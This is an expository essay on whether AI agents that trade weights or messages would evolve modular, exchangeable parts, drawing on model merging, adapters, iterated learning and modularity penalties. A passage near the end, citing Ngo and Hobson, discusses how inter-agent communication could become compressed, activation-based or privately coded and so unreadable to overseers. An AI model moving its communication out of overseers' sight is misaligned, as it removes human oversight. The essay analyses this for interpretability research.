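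Aligning language models takes more than reordering their neurons. Most are transformers, in which every layer reads from and writes to a shared set of internal signals. An engineer can rotate this set of signals, as one might turn the axes of a map, without changing the model's behavior, as long as every layer is adjusted to match. A feature that one model stores along a single axis might therefore be spread across every axis in another. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for rotations and other changes that preserve behavior, and found the first low-barrier paths between independently trained GPT-2 models. Their method can also align models of different widths.

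Li and Shen (2026) took this further in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, using gradient descent on the loss of the blends to adjust both models' internal coordinates. For two independently trained versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment, 4.75 after matching weights and 0.23 after the learned alignment. If the loss is in the usual units, a barrier of 4.60 makes the blend about 100 times less certain of the next word, while 0.23 makes it about 1.26 times less certain. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for the similarly sized OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suspect this is due to differences in training data, initial weights and the course of training.

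Even separately trained language models can sometimes be aligned, but the method requires the two models to have the same architecture and vocabulary, and each pair needs its own learned alignment. A population of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. Aligning every agent to one common standard would take far less work, because each agent would need only one alignment. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that most of the evidence supports only pairwise alignment. It offers some early evidence for a common standard: the barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

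A low barrier also doesn't show that networks could usefully trade skills. Nearly all of these tests blend two parents that do the same job and check whether the result can still do it. To get a maze skill from its neighbour, an agent has to gain an ability it lacks while keeping most of its own.

### Why a common ancestor helps

Agents can avoid most of the alignment problem by starting out as copies of one network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of copies on the same images in different random orders. When they copied a network before any training, blending the finished copies gave results no better than guessing for all but the smallest network they tried. When they trained the network for a while first, blending the finished copies didn't significantly raise the error. ResNet-20 needed 3% of its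 training before the split, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

The early period matters because training is so unstable then. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same examples in the same order, so the only difference was a small change to one copy. Near the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach solutions that could no longer be blended. The same change had no such effect later. Wider networks and those that had already had extensive general training were far more stable, although longer general training made some language models less stable.

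Agents that reproduce by copying already have this shared starting point, but they can still drift apart. Frankle's copies kept learning the same task from the same images, whereas one of the imagined agents may learn to solve mazes while a related agent learns to forecast the weather. Agents might therefore need to exchange weights frequently to keep them compatible enough for further exchange.

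### Exchanges that engineers already use

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to reuse weights. A developer copies a whole trained network and continues training it on a new task. The copy includes everything, even what the new task doesn't need, so it makes no difference whether the original had separate parts.

Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does the same thing repeatedly within a group. Many networks train in parallel. Periodically, a network that is doing badly replaces its weights and settings, such as the size of its training steps, with those of a better one. It then changes the settings slightly and continues training. This comes close to the behaviour that DirectedEvolution, in 2022, thought was missing from machine learning, with a program identifying the successful networks and copying them. But the recipient overwrites its whole network, so again nothing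 rewards modularity.

Adapters are closer to tradable blocks. The developer freezes the original network and trains a small set of additional weights for each new task. In the common low-rank version, a layer's weights W become W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in W. People publish adapters in online libraries, with names and descriptions, for others to download.

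Sharing adapters is an exchange of small, labelled parts, and it works on a large scale. But people designed the format and wrote the labels, and an adapter normally works only with the base network it was trained on. An adapter is stored as a separate file, but it can affect every neuron in a layer. In this way it resembles the components that parameter decomposition looks for, which add up to the layer's weights without dividing its neurons into groups.

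Task arithmetic extracts something similar from an ordinary fine-tuned network. The developer subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and the difference represents what the network learned. Adding several differences to the original can give it several skills:

new weights = original + (maze version − original) + (weather version − original)

If maze training raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.7 and weather training lowers the same weight from 0.5 to 0.3, adding both changes leaves it at 0.5, and the combined network has neither. Both changes survive if the two kinds of training alter different weights. In a population that exchanged weight changes, selection would therefore somewhat favor keeping the changes for each skill in separate weights, even if all the skills relied on the same tangled network.

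DeepMind's PathNet, also from 2017, used selection to decide which parts to reuse. Each layer of a PathNet contains a set of small modules, and a path through the network may use only a few from each layer. Two paths from a population train briefly on a task, and a mutated copy of the better one replaces the other. When the population has learned the first task, the program freezes the modules on the best path, resets the others and evolves new paths for a second task. The new paths can include the frozen modules and reuse their trained weights. In DeepMind's tests on image recognition and games, PathNet generally learned the second task faster than a network trained from scratch.

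PathNet shows that selection can find useful combinations of existing parts. However, the designers chose the boundaries between modules, and all the modules were in one large network, so none had to keep working after being moved to a different one.

### Competition for questions

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that is much closer to the commenter's population. The system keeps an archive of competing models, selects pairs of them and merges each pair. The points where a merged model switches from one parent's weights to the other's can change as the population evolves.

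In each round, the program takes two parents, A and B, and lists their weights in the same order. It picks a random point at which to cut both lists and a random mixing ratio. For example, if the cut falls 30% of the way along and the ratio is 90 to 10, the first 30% of the child's weights are a blend of 90% A and 10% B, and the remaining 70% are a blend of 10% A and 90% B. If the child does better than the worst model in the archive, it replaces that model. Because children become parents in later rounds, later models can consist of many segments with different mixtures.

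Competition keeps the models different. Each test question has a limited amount of credit, which the models that answer it have to share:

fitness of a model = sum over questions of (credit available × model's score ÷ total score of all models)

If all 20 models in an archive answer a question correctly, each receives a twentieth of a point. If only one does, it receives the whole point. This scoring counteracts the danger that every model will drop the same unusual skills when space is short.

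The program chooses the first parent for its fitness and the second for its "attraction", which is high if the second parent does well on questions that the first gets wrong, especially those that few others can answer. The imagined agents needed labels to find a neighbour with the right skill, but this program uses public test scores, and nobody has to know where in the network the skill is.

In their first experiment, Abrantes and colleagues evolved digit classifiers with 19,210 weights from random starts, using only mutation and merging, with no gradient descent. The system did about as well as CMA-ES, a well-known evolutionary method, and ten runs took about an hour, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES. Weakening the competition made the population settle sooner on a worse solution. The movable cut made very little difference in these runs, but it became crucial when the population started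 from two trained specialists, one for digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9.

The second experiment merged two language models that had seven billion parameters each and shared the Llama 2 architecture. One was good at school mathematics and the other at tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The table gives averages over three runs for the merged models.

| Model, from Abrantes and colleagues | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
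|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged, full system | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged, without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Merged, without movable cuts | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Merged by CMA-ES, with one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The merged model succeeded by its own standard, since neither parent could do both jobs, but it transferred the skills unevenly. It kept nearly all of the web specialist's ability but only 54% of the other parent's mathematical ability. If both skills had transferred fully, the average score would have been about 82. Movable cuts raised the average by 2.3 points, so finding the right boundaries helps somewhat. Attraction added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, although the paper describes both features as crucial.

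The third experiment merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese captions and the others mainly on English ones. The merged generator matched pictures to Japanese captions slightly better than its Japanese parent did (84.9 against 84.0 out of 100). It also produced more similar pictures from Japanese captions and their English translations than any of its parents did, though the team had selected it using only Japanese captions. Abrantes and colleagues took the component that reads the caption unchanged from the Japanese model, because they knew what it was for, and blended only the component that makes the picture. The study's cleanest transfer of a part therefore used a boundary that engineers had drawn rather than one found by evolution.

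Abrantes and colleagues did not measure modularity in any of their experiments. They did not compute Q, switch off groups of neurons or check whether the segments between cuts had distinct functions. The experiments with language models and image generators used no mutation or further training, so the program could only rearrange and blend what the original models contained. Only the digit classifiers that evolved from scratch had much opportunity to become easier to divide, and in those runs the position of the cut made little difference. Perhaps the networks had become so compatible that any cut worked, or perhaps mutation produced most of the improvement. These networks are small enough that someone could, in an afternoon, compare their modularity with that of networks evolved without merging.

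The paper hypothesizes, but doesn't test, that models evolving together are under strong pressure to remain compatible, because a model that can't merge with the rest leaves no viable offspring and dies out. This seems plausible, but models can also remain compatible by remaining alike. When Abrantes and colleagues used an ordinary genetic algorithm on the language models, with nothing to preserve diversity, the archive collapsed to copies of a single model, which were perfectly compatible but had no differing weights to exchange.

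### Genes that work in any company

In biology, constant mixing may change the parts themselves. Sex is puzzling because it breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, proposed that by breaking up these combinations, sex favours gene variants that do well in many different ones.

Suppose that gene variant P gives an animal a fitness of 1.5 when paired with variant Q of another gene, but only 0.5 when paired with any other variant of that gene. A rival to P, called G, gives 1.1 with every partner. Without sex, P and Q are inherited together, and their descendants take over. Sex pairs P with a new partner in each generation. If a quarter of the available partners are Q, P's average fitness is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75, so G spreads instead. P would have a higher average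 fitness than G only if Q made up more than 60% of the partners.

Livnat and colleagues used numerical models of populations to show that sex favours genes that work well in many different combinations, under a wide range of conditions. The effect appears while the population is still changing, and they thought this was why theories of its final state had missed it. In a 2010 sequel, they argued that sex also leads genes to have separate effects on fitness, which is a kind of modularity.

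If selection acts on traded blocks as it does on P and G, the blocks that spread will be those that work in many hosts, even if donors are not selected for helping other networks.

The inventors of dropout made the same comparison in 2014, because dropout keeps changing which neurons a neuron works with, much as sex keeps changing which genes a gene works with. But in the networks that Lange and colleagues studied, dropout mainly produced groups of near-identical neurons. Pressure to work with changing partners can evidently produce redundant copies as well as parts with different functions.

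Genes also have an advantage over neurons in separately trained networks because a gene usually has the same place on the chromosome in both parents. A child therefore receives one version of each gene rather than two of one and none of another. Sakana's system relies on a similar convention when it lists both parents' weights in the same order. Unlike sexual species, independently trained networks don't start with such a convention and would have to acquire one.

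### Copies that don't need modules

If all the agents are identical copies, they can share everything they learn without having any parts to speak of. Suppose that two copies with weights w train on different examples, with losses L₁ and L₂. The slope of the combined loss is the sum of the separate slopes:

∇(L₁ + L₂)(w) = ∇L₁(w) + ∇L₂(w)

If both copies apply both updates, each learns what a single network would have learned from all the examples. Developers train large models across thousands of chips this way, and it still works reasonably well when some updates arrive a little late. Nobody needs to know which weights hold which skill. A company with a million copies of one model could gather updates or difficult examples from all of them and send out an improved version every few hours.

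The objection is powerful because this is roughly how large models are already trained. But it assumes that one network can hold everything the copies need. If the imagined agents were identical, they would all have the same four skills, and none of them could solve the other sixteen kinds of problem. A severe shortage of storage forces the agents to specialise, and specialists can't simply apply each other's updates. When storage is plentiful, a developer can avoid this difficulty by making the network larger.

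The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut raises a related doubt in an essay that builds on Ngo's *Shaping safer goals*. Genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so animals that can learn from each other have a large advantage. An artificial agent can inherit all of its parent's learned weights, as a copied network does in population-based training, one of Sourbut's examples. He expects this to reduce the pressure to develop other ways of passing on knowledge.

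He was thinking mainly of agents that teach each other while they are running, but the point applies equally to trading weights. An agent that inherits its parent's skills has less need to get skills from its neighbours. Sourbut adds that inheritance is a good substitute only where the world stays much the same. If agents keep meeting problems that their ancestors never faced, they still need another source of knowledge. An experimenter could also restrict what offspring inherit, but this would be much less efficient, and developers would be reluctant to do it without a strong reason.

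### When separate parts pay for themselves

These alternatives change the simple sum for the invented population, which compared the gain from acquiring a skill with the 3% that modularity cost. An agent that could get the same skill in some other way gains only the difference. As an illustration, with made-up numbers, separate parts are worth having if

f × q × g > c

where f is the number of exchanges per day, q is the chance that a block works in its new host, g is how much better a working block is than the next best way of getting the skill, and c is the daily cost of being modular. Both g and c are in days of work.

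Suppose the next best option is to load another specialist's entire network, which takes four days over the original channel, while a block takes one. If an agent loses a third of a day's work for each day it waits, the block saves it one day's work. If c is 0.03 and every block works in its new host, modularity gives a net gain when the agent makes an exchange at least once every 33 days. If half of the blocks fail, it has to make one at least every 17 days or so.

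If the channel were ten times faster, the whole network would arrive in less than half a day, and sending a block instead would save only a tenth of a day's work. Even if every block worked, the agent would have to make an exchange about every three days for modularity to be worthwhile. Agents therefore gain less from dividing their networks into parts as entire networks become easier to send.

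## Does a narrow channel make what passes through it more structured?

So far, a slow channel has mattered only because it makes large transfers take a long time. It might also change what agents send. If only a little of a skill can get through, the skills that survive many transfers may be those with some internal structure, just as people can pass on a rhyme more accurately than a string of random digits.

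Any added structure would come from limited transmission, which can occur without limited storage. The human brain stores a great deal, but people inherit very little of it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that the human genome holds about a billion bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex would take at least a million billion.

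It also matters whether a channel is slow or incomplete. The invented agents' channel is slow, but an agent that waits long enough gets an exact copy of its neighbour's weights, however disorderly they are. If the channel closed partway through, the agent would have to guess the missing weights, and it could guess well only if they followed some pattern in the weights it had already received.

### Words for 27 pictures

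Linguists study this kind of guessing through iterated learning, in which each learner sees a sample of what the previous learner produced, then produces the material the next one learns from. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tried this with university students, who thought they were learning an alien language.

The language had a written word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle, coloured black, blue or red, that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first student in a chain studied random words for 14 of the pictures and then typed a word for each of the 27. The next student studied 14 of those answers, chosen at random, and the chain continued for ten students. None of them guessed that their lessons came from another person's answers.

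In all four chains, the language became much easier to pass on, but mainly because the number of words fell from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had different words according to their shape. One student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Someone who has seen 14 of the pictures can apply these rules to the other 13.

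Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains with a filter. If a word stood for several pictures, the next student saw it with only one of them, so ambiguous words couldn't spread. These languages still had between 12 and 23 words after ten students. In one chain, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, with one exception, the word for the bouncing red circle.

A language like that has only nine parts to learn, three for each property. A random set of 14 pictures includes all nine more than 99.8% of the time, so the next student can nearly always work out the words for the remaining pictures. If the 27 words are unrelated, the student can't work out any that weren't in the set.

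The channel was equally narrow with and without the filter, so narrowness alone didn't produce words with parts. The languages first became simpler by dropping distinctions, and they kept more distinctions only when ambiguity no longer helped a word survive. A population of agents could similarly end up with skills that transfer perfectly because they have become too simple to do much. The agents would need pressure to keep the skills useful, such as problems that the simplified versions can't solve.

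### Starting each generation with blank networks

The students already spoke a language whose words have parts, which could have influenced their answers. The team replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because similar students produced a different kind of structure when there was no filter. Experiments with networks avoid the influence of a language already known.

In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), one network, the speaker, described an object to another, the listener, using a short string of arbitrary symbols. The listener had to pick the object from a line-up. There were 64 possible objects, each with two attributes, such as colour and shape, that could take eight values each. In each generation, a new speaker with random weights trained briefly on its predecessor's messages, and a new listener learned from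 the speaker. The two then trained together by playing the game. Finally, the speaker labelled the objects, and its successor trained on those labels.

The team also tried replacing only one of the two networks, or neither, and tested each version on objects that were not in its training data.

| Networks replaced each generation, from Ren and colleagues | Accuracy on familiar objects | Accuracy on 8 new objects | Accuracy on 32 new objects |
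|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.6% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 94.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 97.6% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both | 98.6% | 84.7% | 55.8% |

(The figures for familiar objects come from the runs with eight new ones.)

The permanent pair did just as well on familiar objects, so nothing in the game pushed it towards a more orderly code. With two-symbol messages drawn from eight symbols, there are about 10^89 ways to give each of the 64 objects its own message, and all of them work equally well for a pair that never changes and never meets a new object. Only about three billion use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. Such codes are therefore as hard to find by chance as modular designs were for evolution, but the arrival of new learners favours them.

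Ren and colleagues measured structure by topographic similarity, which is high if similar objects have similar messages and reaches 1 for a perfect code. They limited transmission by varying how long the new speaker trained. With 100 rounds, the speaker learned almost nothing and the final similarity was about 0.20. Similarity reached 0.94 with 2,000 rounds but only 0.84 with 8,000. A network that is learning a messy code picks up the regular patterns first, so its messages are temporarily more orderly than the ones it is copying. If training stops at that point, the next generation gets the more orderly version. With longer training, the network learns the irregularities too.

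Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, came closer to the commenter's teams of agents. They paired 16 speakers with 16 listeners at random and replaced a quarter of the agents every 5,000 training steps. In some runs the replacements had a standard design, while in others they had slightly mutated versions of the most successful agents' designs. Success meant doing well early in life, so selection favoured fast learners. The populations improved most when their designs could evolve along with the language. This supports the idea that a shared architecture and a shared code can develop together, although the researchers selected for fast learning directly instead of letting it emerge.

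The benefit also depends on how the learner receives its input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), networks had to communicate the numbers of two kinds of object. Codes with parts developed when the input was an image or in a format the paper calls "concatenation", but not when it was in one called "bag". Over the generations, the codes take on whatever structure the learners find easy, which may not be easy for a person.

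### Codes that work without clear parts

Other experiments show that networks can communicate well in codes with little visible structure. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks to send and reconstruct descriptions with two to four attributes, each with up to 100 values. They used 90% of the combinations for training and tested the networks on the rest. The pairs reconstructed new combinations almost perfectly, provided there were enough possible descriptions.

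The team used several measures of structure. One measured how closely each position in a message was tied to a single attribute. For each position, they compared how much information its symbol carried about each attribute, subtracted the second-highest amount from the highest, and divided by the total information at that position. The average over all positions is 1 if each position is about a single attribute. In one setting, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.72. Only four of the 141 settings showed a significant correlation between accuracy and any of the measures.

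This doesn't necessarily contradict Ren's result, in which structure and accuracy on new objects rose together, because Ren's networks had only 64 objects, few enough for a pair to memorise. Memorising is harder with thousands of combinations, and Chaabouni's networks found general rules that didn't divide into the kind of parts the researchers were measuring. Codes that scored above 0.5 on that measure did usually handle new combinations well, so clear parts were useful but not necessary.

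A narrow channel didn't force the networks to build messages from parts either. A perfect code needs only as many possible messages as there are descriptions. In the larger settings, the networks learned the game only if they had, on average, at least 5.9 times that many. When the channel was too narrow, training failed before a compact code could appear.

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier experiment in which networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, the reverse of the pattern in human languages. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker faced no penalty for length. A maximum length therefore doesn't encourage brevity unless it is low enough to rule out messages the speaker would otherwise send, or training also penalizes each symbol.

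Chaabouni and colleagues did find, in line with Ren's results, that new networks learned the more structured codes more easily, even when their design differed from that of the networks that had developed the codes. They concluded that ordinary use doesn't produce structure, but that a structured code is more likely to spread once it appears.

Even this advantage depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) tested hand-written codes and found that networks could learn some codes without parts at least as fast as codes with them. For example, a message could contain the sum and difference of two numbers rather than the numbers themselves, like the two middle neurons in the earlier toy network. The sum can then be read directly, but the original numbers have to be worked out. New networks learn a code more easily when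 it suits their task, and that code will look modular to a person only if the task divides where a person would divide it.

### Growing a large network from a small one

In all of these experiments, the learner had to infer a code from behaviour. An agent that copies a block of its neighbour's weights gets the whole block, so it has nothing to infer. For a transmission bottleneck to have a similar effect on weights, an agent would have to receive a short description of the network and rebuild it from that.

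Shuvaev and colleagues built a system that does this, modelled on the way a genome specifies a brain. In their digit recogniser, every neuron has a label of ten binary digits. A small network takes the labels of two neurons, bᵢ and bⱼ, and outputs the weight between them:

wᵢⱼ = g(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Running a small network on every pair of connected neurons produces all the weights in a layer of the large network. The researchers trained the large network for a short time, then trained the small networks to predict its new weights. They replaced the large network's weights with these predictions and repeated this 500 times. The predictions are never exact, so the large network gradually settles on weights that perform its task and are also easy to predict.

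| Task, from Shuvaev and colleagues | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small networks | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits, smaller generator | 636,010 | 613 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task, so most of the ability came through a channel between 92 and 1,038 times smaller than the network. When the team shuffled the generated weights of the digit recogniser, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that it depended on how the weights were arranged.

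The effect on other tasks was mixed. Generated weights from the digit recogniser slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. Generated weights from the photograph network helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a direct copy of the trained weights did, even though they came from a description 92 times smaller. When the team transferred only the first layer, the network with generated weights reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

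Compression seems to have removed details specific to the original photographs from the early layers, leaving features useful for many kinds of image. In the digit recogniser, the compressed network's main patterns looked like edge detectors, while the ordinary network's looked more like filters for particular digits. In another test, ordinary training often taught a simulated cheetah to move by tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks compressed about fivefold learned only normal running, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

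This evidence suggests that the generated networks are simpler, but it doesn't show that they are modular. The main experiments measured compression, accuracy and transfer. They didn't test whether the wiring divides into groups or whether those groups do different jobs. A network in which every weight is 0.5 can be described with one number, yet it has no modules. A network of ten isolated blocks with random weights inside them is highly modular, but describing it takes a separate number for every weight in the blocks. A small network could easily generate blocks, for example by connecting neurons only if their labels start with the same digits, but it could just as easily generate stripes or gradients, and nothing in the training favours blocks.

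The description would be hard to exchange in pieces. Each number in a small generator network affects weights throughout the layer it generates, so no part of the generator corresponds to one skill. The only clean divisions are between layers, because the designers gave each layer its own generator.

This kind of compression could remove the reason for having separate parts. At the 92-fold rate, one of the invented agents could send a description of its whole network in about an hour, though the recipient would get a somewhat worse network. Asking for a single block instead would save little time. An agent could also keep compressed descriptions of many specialists and unpack one when needed, so it would have less reason to trade.

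### Bandwidth between agents at work

Agents also pass each other information while they work, and limiting how much they pass might make a group of them easier to interpret. Ngo suggested this in 2020 in *AGIs as collectives*, which considers many generally intelligent AIs working together as a group of people does. They would need some standard language, whereas the modules inside a single AI might develop specialised ways of communicating. Human language carries much less information than thought does, but AIs could exchange data as fast as their developers allowed.

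Donald Hobson replied that a narrow channel has two opposing effects. If agents have one bit of vital information and gigabytes of slightly useful information, a one-bit channel shows which bit matters. But a tight limit also rewards compression, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decompress it. The agents could use any pattern that would help an outsider break the code to shorten the message further.

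Very short messages are easy to study even if the code is arbitrary. A researcher can send the listener all 64 messages in Ren's game and record its response to each. If the halves of Béna and Goodman's networks exchanged a single bit, a researcher could learn what it meant by flipping it. But a 100-bit message has more possible values than anyone could test, so understanding it depends on finding structure in the code.

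Hobson's point is about perfect compression, and the networks in these experiments are far from it. Chaabouni's networks needed several times as many possible messages as a perfect code would, and many of their codes were still hard to read. Spare capacity doesn't make a code legible if nothing rewards the agents for legibility.

Language models already use a fairly narrow, readable channel when they send each other text. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 words and word fragments conveys at most 17 bits with each one. Its internal signal for that word or fragment at one layer can carry about 65,000 bits if it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes pausing one model partway through its computation and combining its signals with another model's. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a network to translate one model's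 cache, the stored results of its work on the text so far, into a form another model can use. Both papers report that their methods perform better than exchanging text.

Exchanges like these produce long lists of numbers instead of sentences, so nobody could read the log directly. Interpretability tools built for the sending model might still work on them, particularly between copies of the same model. Text is readable partly because each new model learns it from human writing, not only because its bandwidth is low. Two agents that talked only to each other could stay within the same 17 bits per word and gradually give the words private meanings.

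### Newcomers and permanent partners

Whether Ngo's effect or Hobson's is stronger depends partly on how often someone new has to learn the code. The total cost of a code is roughly

(messages sent × bits per message) + (newcomers × bits needed to teach the code)

In Ren's game with two-symbol messages, it takes about 296 bits to specify an arbitrary assignment of messages to objects. If the newcomer already knows that one symbol is for colour and the other for shape, it takes only about 32 bits to specify the rest, which is 264 fewer. Suppose, as an illustration, that an irregular code can save a tenth of a bit per message by giving common objects shorter names. If a newcomer arrives every 1,000 messages, the irregular code saves 100 bits on messages but takes 264 more to teach, so the structured code uses fewer bits overall. If a newcomer arrives only every 10,000 messages, the irregular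 code saves 1,000 bits on messages, which more than makes up for the extra teaching.

Permanent partners have no newcomers to teach, so a bandwidth limit pushes them only towards compression, and Hobson is right about the result. Frequent newcomers put arbitrary codes at a disadvantage, which favours Ngo's hope, but only if the newcomers start without the code and the population does worse while they learn it. The 32-bit figure also assumes that newcomers expect the code to divide into colour and shape, which a network may not.

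The invented agents reproduce by copying, so each one starts with the whole code, and the population can turn over many times without any agent having to learn it. In this respect the population resembles Ren's permanent pair. An experimenter could restore the pressure by randomizing each new agent's message-handling weights, though every generation would then spend time relearning the code. Regular contact between separate lineages might also restore it, since agents from one lineage wouldn't know the other's code.

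## Can regularisation keep the parts and their exchange simple?

Frequent newcomers keep a code orderly only indirectly. The commenter suggested regularisation, which is more direct, because it puts a price on complexity. Training then minimises

total loss = task error + λ × complexity

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Several teams have used penalties like this to get separate parts inside a single network, without a population or any trading. It is harder to apply one to the exchange between networks, because it is less obvious what to measure.

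### What each penalty favours

In the small model that Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues solved by hand, two weights had to add up to 1. The table shows the value of different penalties for three such pairs of weights. In the last row, the penalty on each weight is proportional to the length of its link, and the second link is three times as long as the first.

| Penalty | ½ and ½ | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
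|---|---|---|---|
| L2: sum of squared weights | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| L1: sum of weight sizes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic: sum of log(size + 1) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| L0: number of nonzero weights | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance-weighted L1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The L2 penalty is lower when the work is spread over many small weights. Its pull towards zero also weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty is the same for all three solutions here, but its pull stays constant, so in a larger network it removes weights that contribute little. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, use the logarithmic version because L1 penalises one weight of size 2x as much as two of size x, and they wanted a lower penalty for the single weight. L0 measures sparsity most directly, but gradient descent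 can't minimise it because the count of nonzero weights changes in jumps.

The logarithmic penalty and L0 both favour keeping one link, but it makes no difference to them which one. A network in which every neuron keeps ten links to random partners is sparse and still has no groups. The distance-weighted penalty favours the short link in particular, so neurons that work together should end up as neighbours. (A clusterability loss is more direct still, and charges for links between groups that the experimenter has fixed in advance.)

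### Giving neurons an address

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspected that artificial networks are less modular than brains because their training doesn't penalise long connections. The usual penalties stay the same however the neurons in a layer are arranged. Their remedy, brain-inspired modular training, adds a penalty that grows with connection length. It resembles the connection cost in Clune's evolved networks, but uses gradient descent.

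Each neuron gets a position on a flat sheet, with one row per layer. The length d of a link is the sideways distance between its ends plus a fixed gap between the rows. Training then minimises

task error + λ × sum over links of (d × size of weight)

plus a small charge for the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Long links now shrink faster than short ones. But a useful neuron may have started out in a bad place, and gradient descent can move its job elsewhere only by weakening links that the network needs.

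The program therefore also swaps neurons. Suppose a neuron has two links of weight 1, each reaching five spaces sideways. Their sideways distance adds 10 to the penalty. Another neuron sits directly in line with the other ends of those links and also connects to them, but with weights of 0.1. If the two neurons trade places and keep their links, the strong links add nothing for sideways distance and the weak ones add 1. The network still computes the same thing. Trying every arrangement would take far too long, so in a typical run, every 200 training steps, the program picks the neurons with the largest total weights and makes the best available swap for each.

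One network had to compute (x₁ + x₃)³ and x₂² + sin(πx₄) from four inputs. It split into two halves, one for each formula. Another had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and it computed each square once and reused it. This fits Béna and Goodman's suggestion that scarcity encourages sharing. However, the task was easier than Csordás's two additions in one respect, because each square came from a single input and the network didn't have to route different numbers to the same part.

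Some modules in the wiring were only part of a skill. A network that learned addition on a 59-hour clock formed three parallel branches. Accuracy was 100% with all three and fell to between 15% and 34% when the researchers removed any one of them. Each branch seems to supply part of the evidence. The researchers compared the branches to voters in a majority vote, but a majority of three normally survives the loss of one voter. An agent that took only one branch from its neighbour would be unable to do the addition, even though the branch looks like a module in a diagram.

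Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest or absent. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On one of the formulas, the error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but remained small.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a recurrent network with 400 neurons on a square grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, many of which share steps. After training, it depended mainly on about 100 neurons, and those with similar roles were close together. The team shuffled the positions of these important neurons 10,000 times and found that the trained network was clearly more clustered than the shuffled versions. Networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty were not clearly more clustered than their own shuffled versions.

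That contrast is weaker than it looks, because moving a neuron doesn't change an L1 network's loss, so the same groups could be there but scattered across the grid. A more impressive result is that the distance penalty gave a better trade-off between error and wiring than L1 did, although it only matched L1 in one-dimensional layouts, including one trained on 84 harder tasks. Some fairly strong long links also survived, and the team thinks they probably connect the modules. If so, the penalty shortens the wiring inside modules but leaves the connections between them, which an agent would have to reattach after a trade.

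### A module for each direction

Soligo and colleagues tested what the modules do using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a four-by-four grid. In another it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a third task added another dimension. The network received the objects' coordinates relative to the agent and output a direction to move. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

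Their penalty was

λ × sum over links of log((d − 0.95) × size of weight + 1)

Link lengths ran from 1 to about 1.41. When weights are small, subtracting 0.95 from each length penalises the longest link about nine times as heavily as the shortest, instead of 1.4 times. The team raised λ gradually after the agents had begun to learn, removed the weakest weights and neurons, and then trained without the penalty to recover some performance. As in brain-inspired modular training, neurons could swap places.

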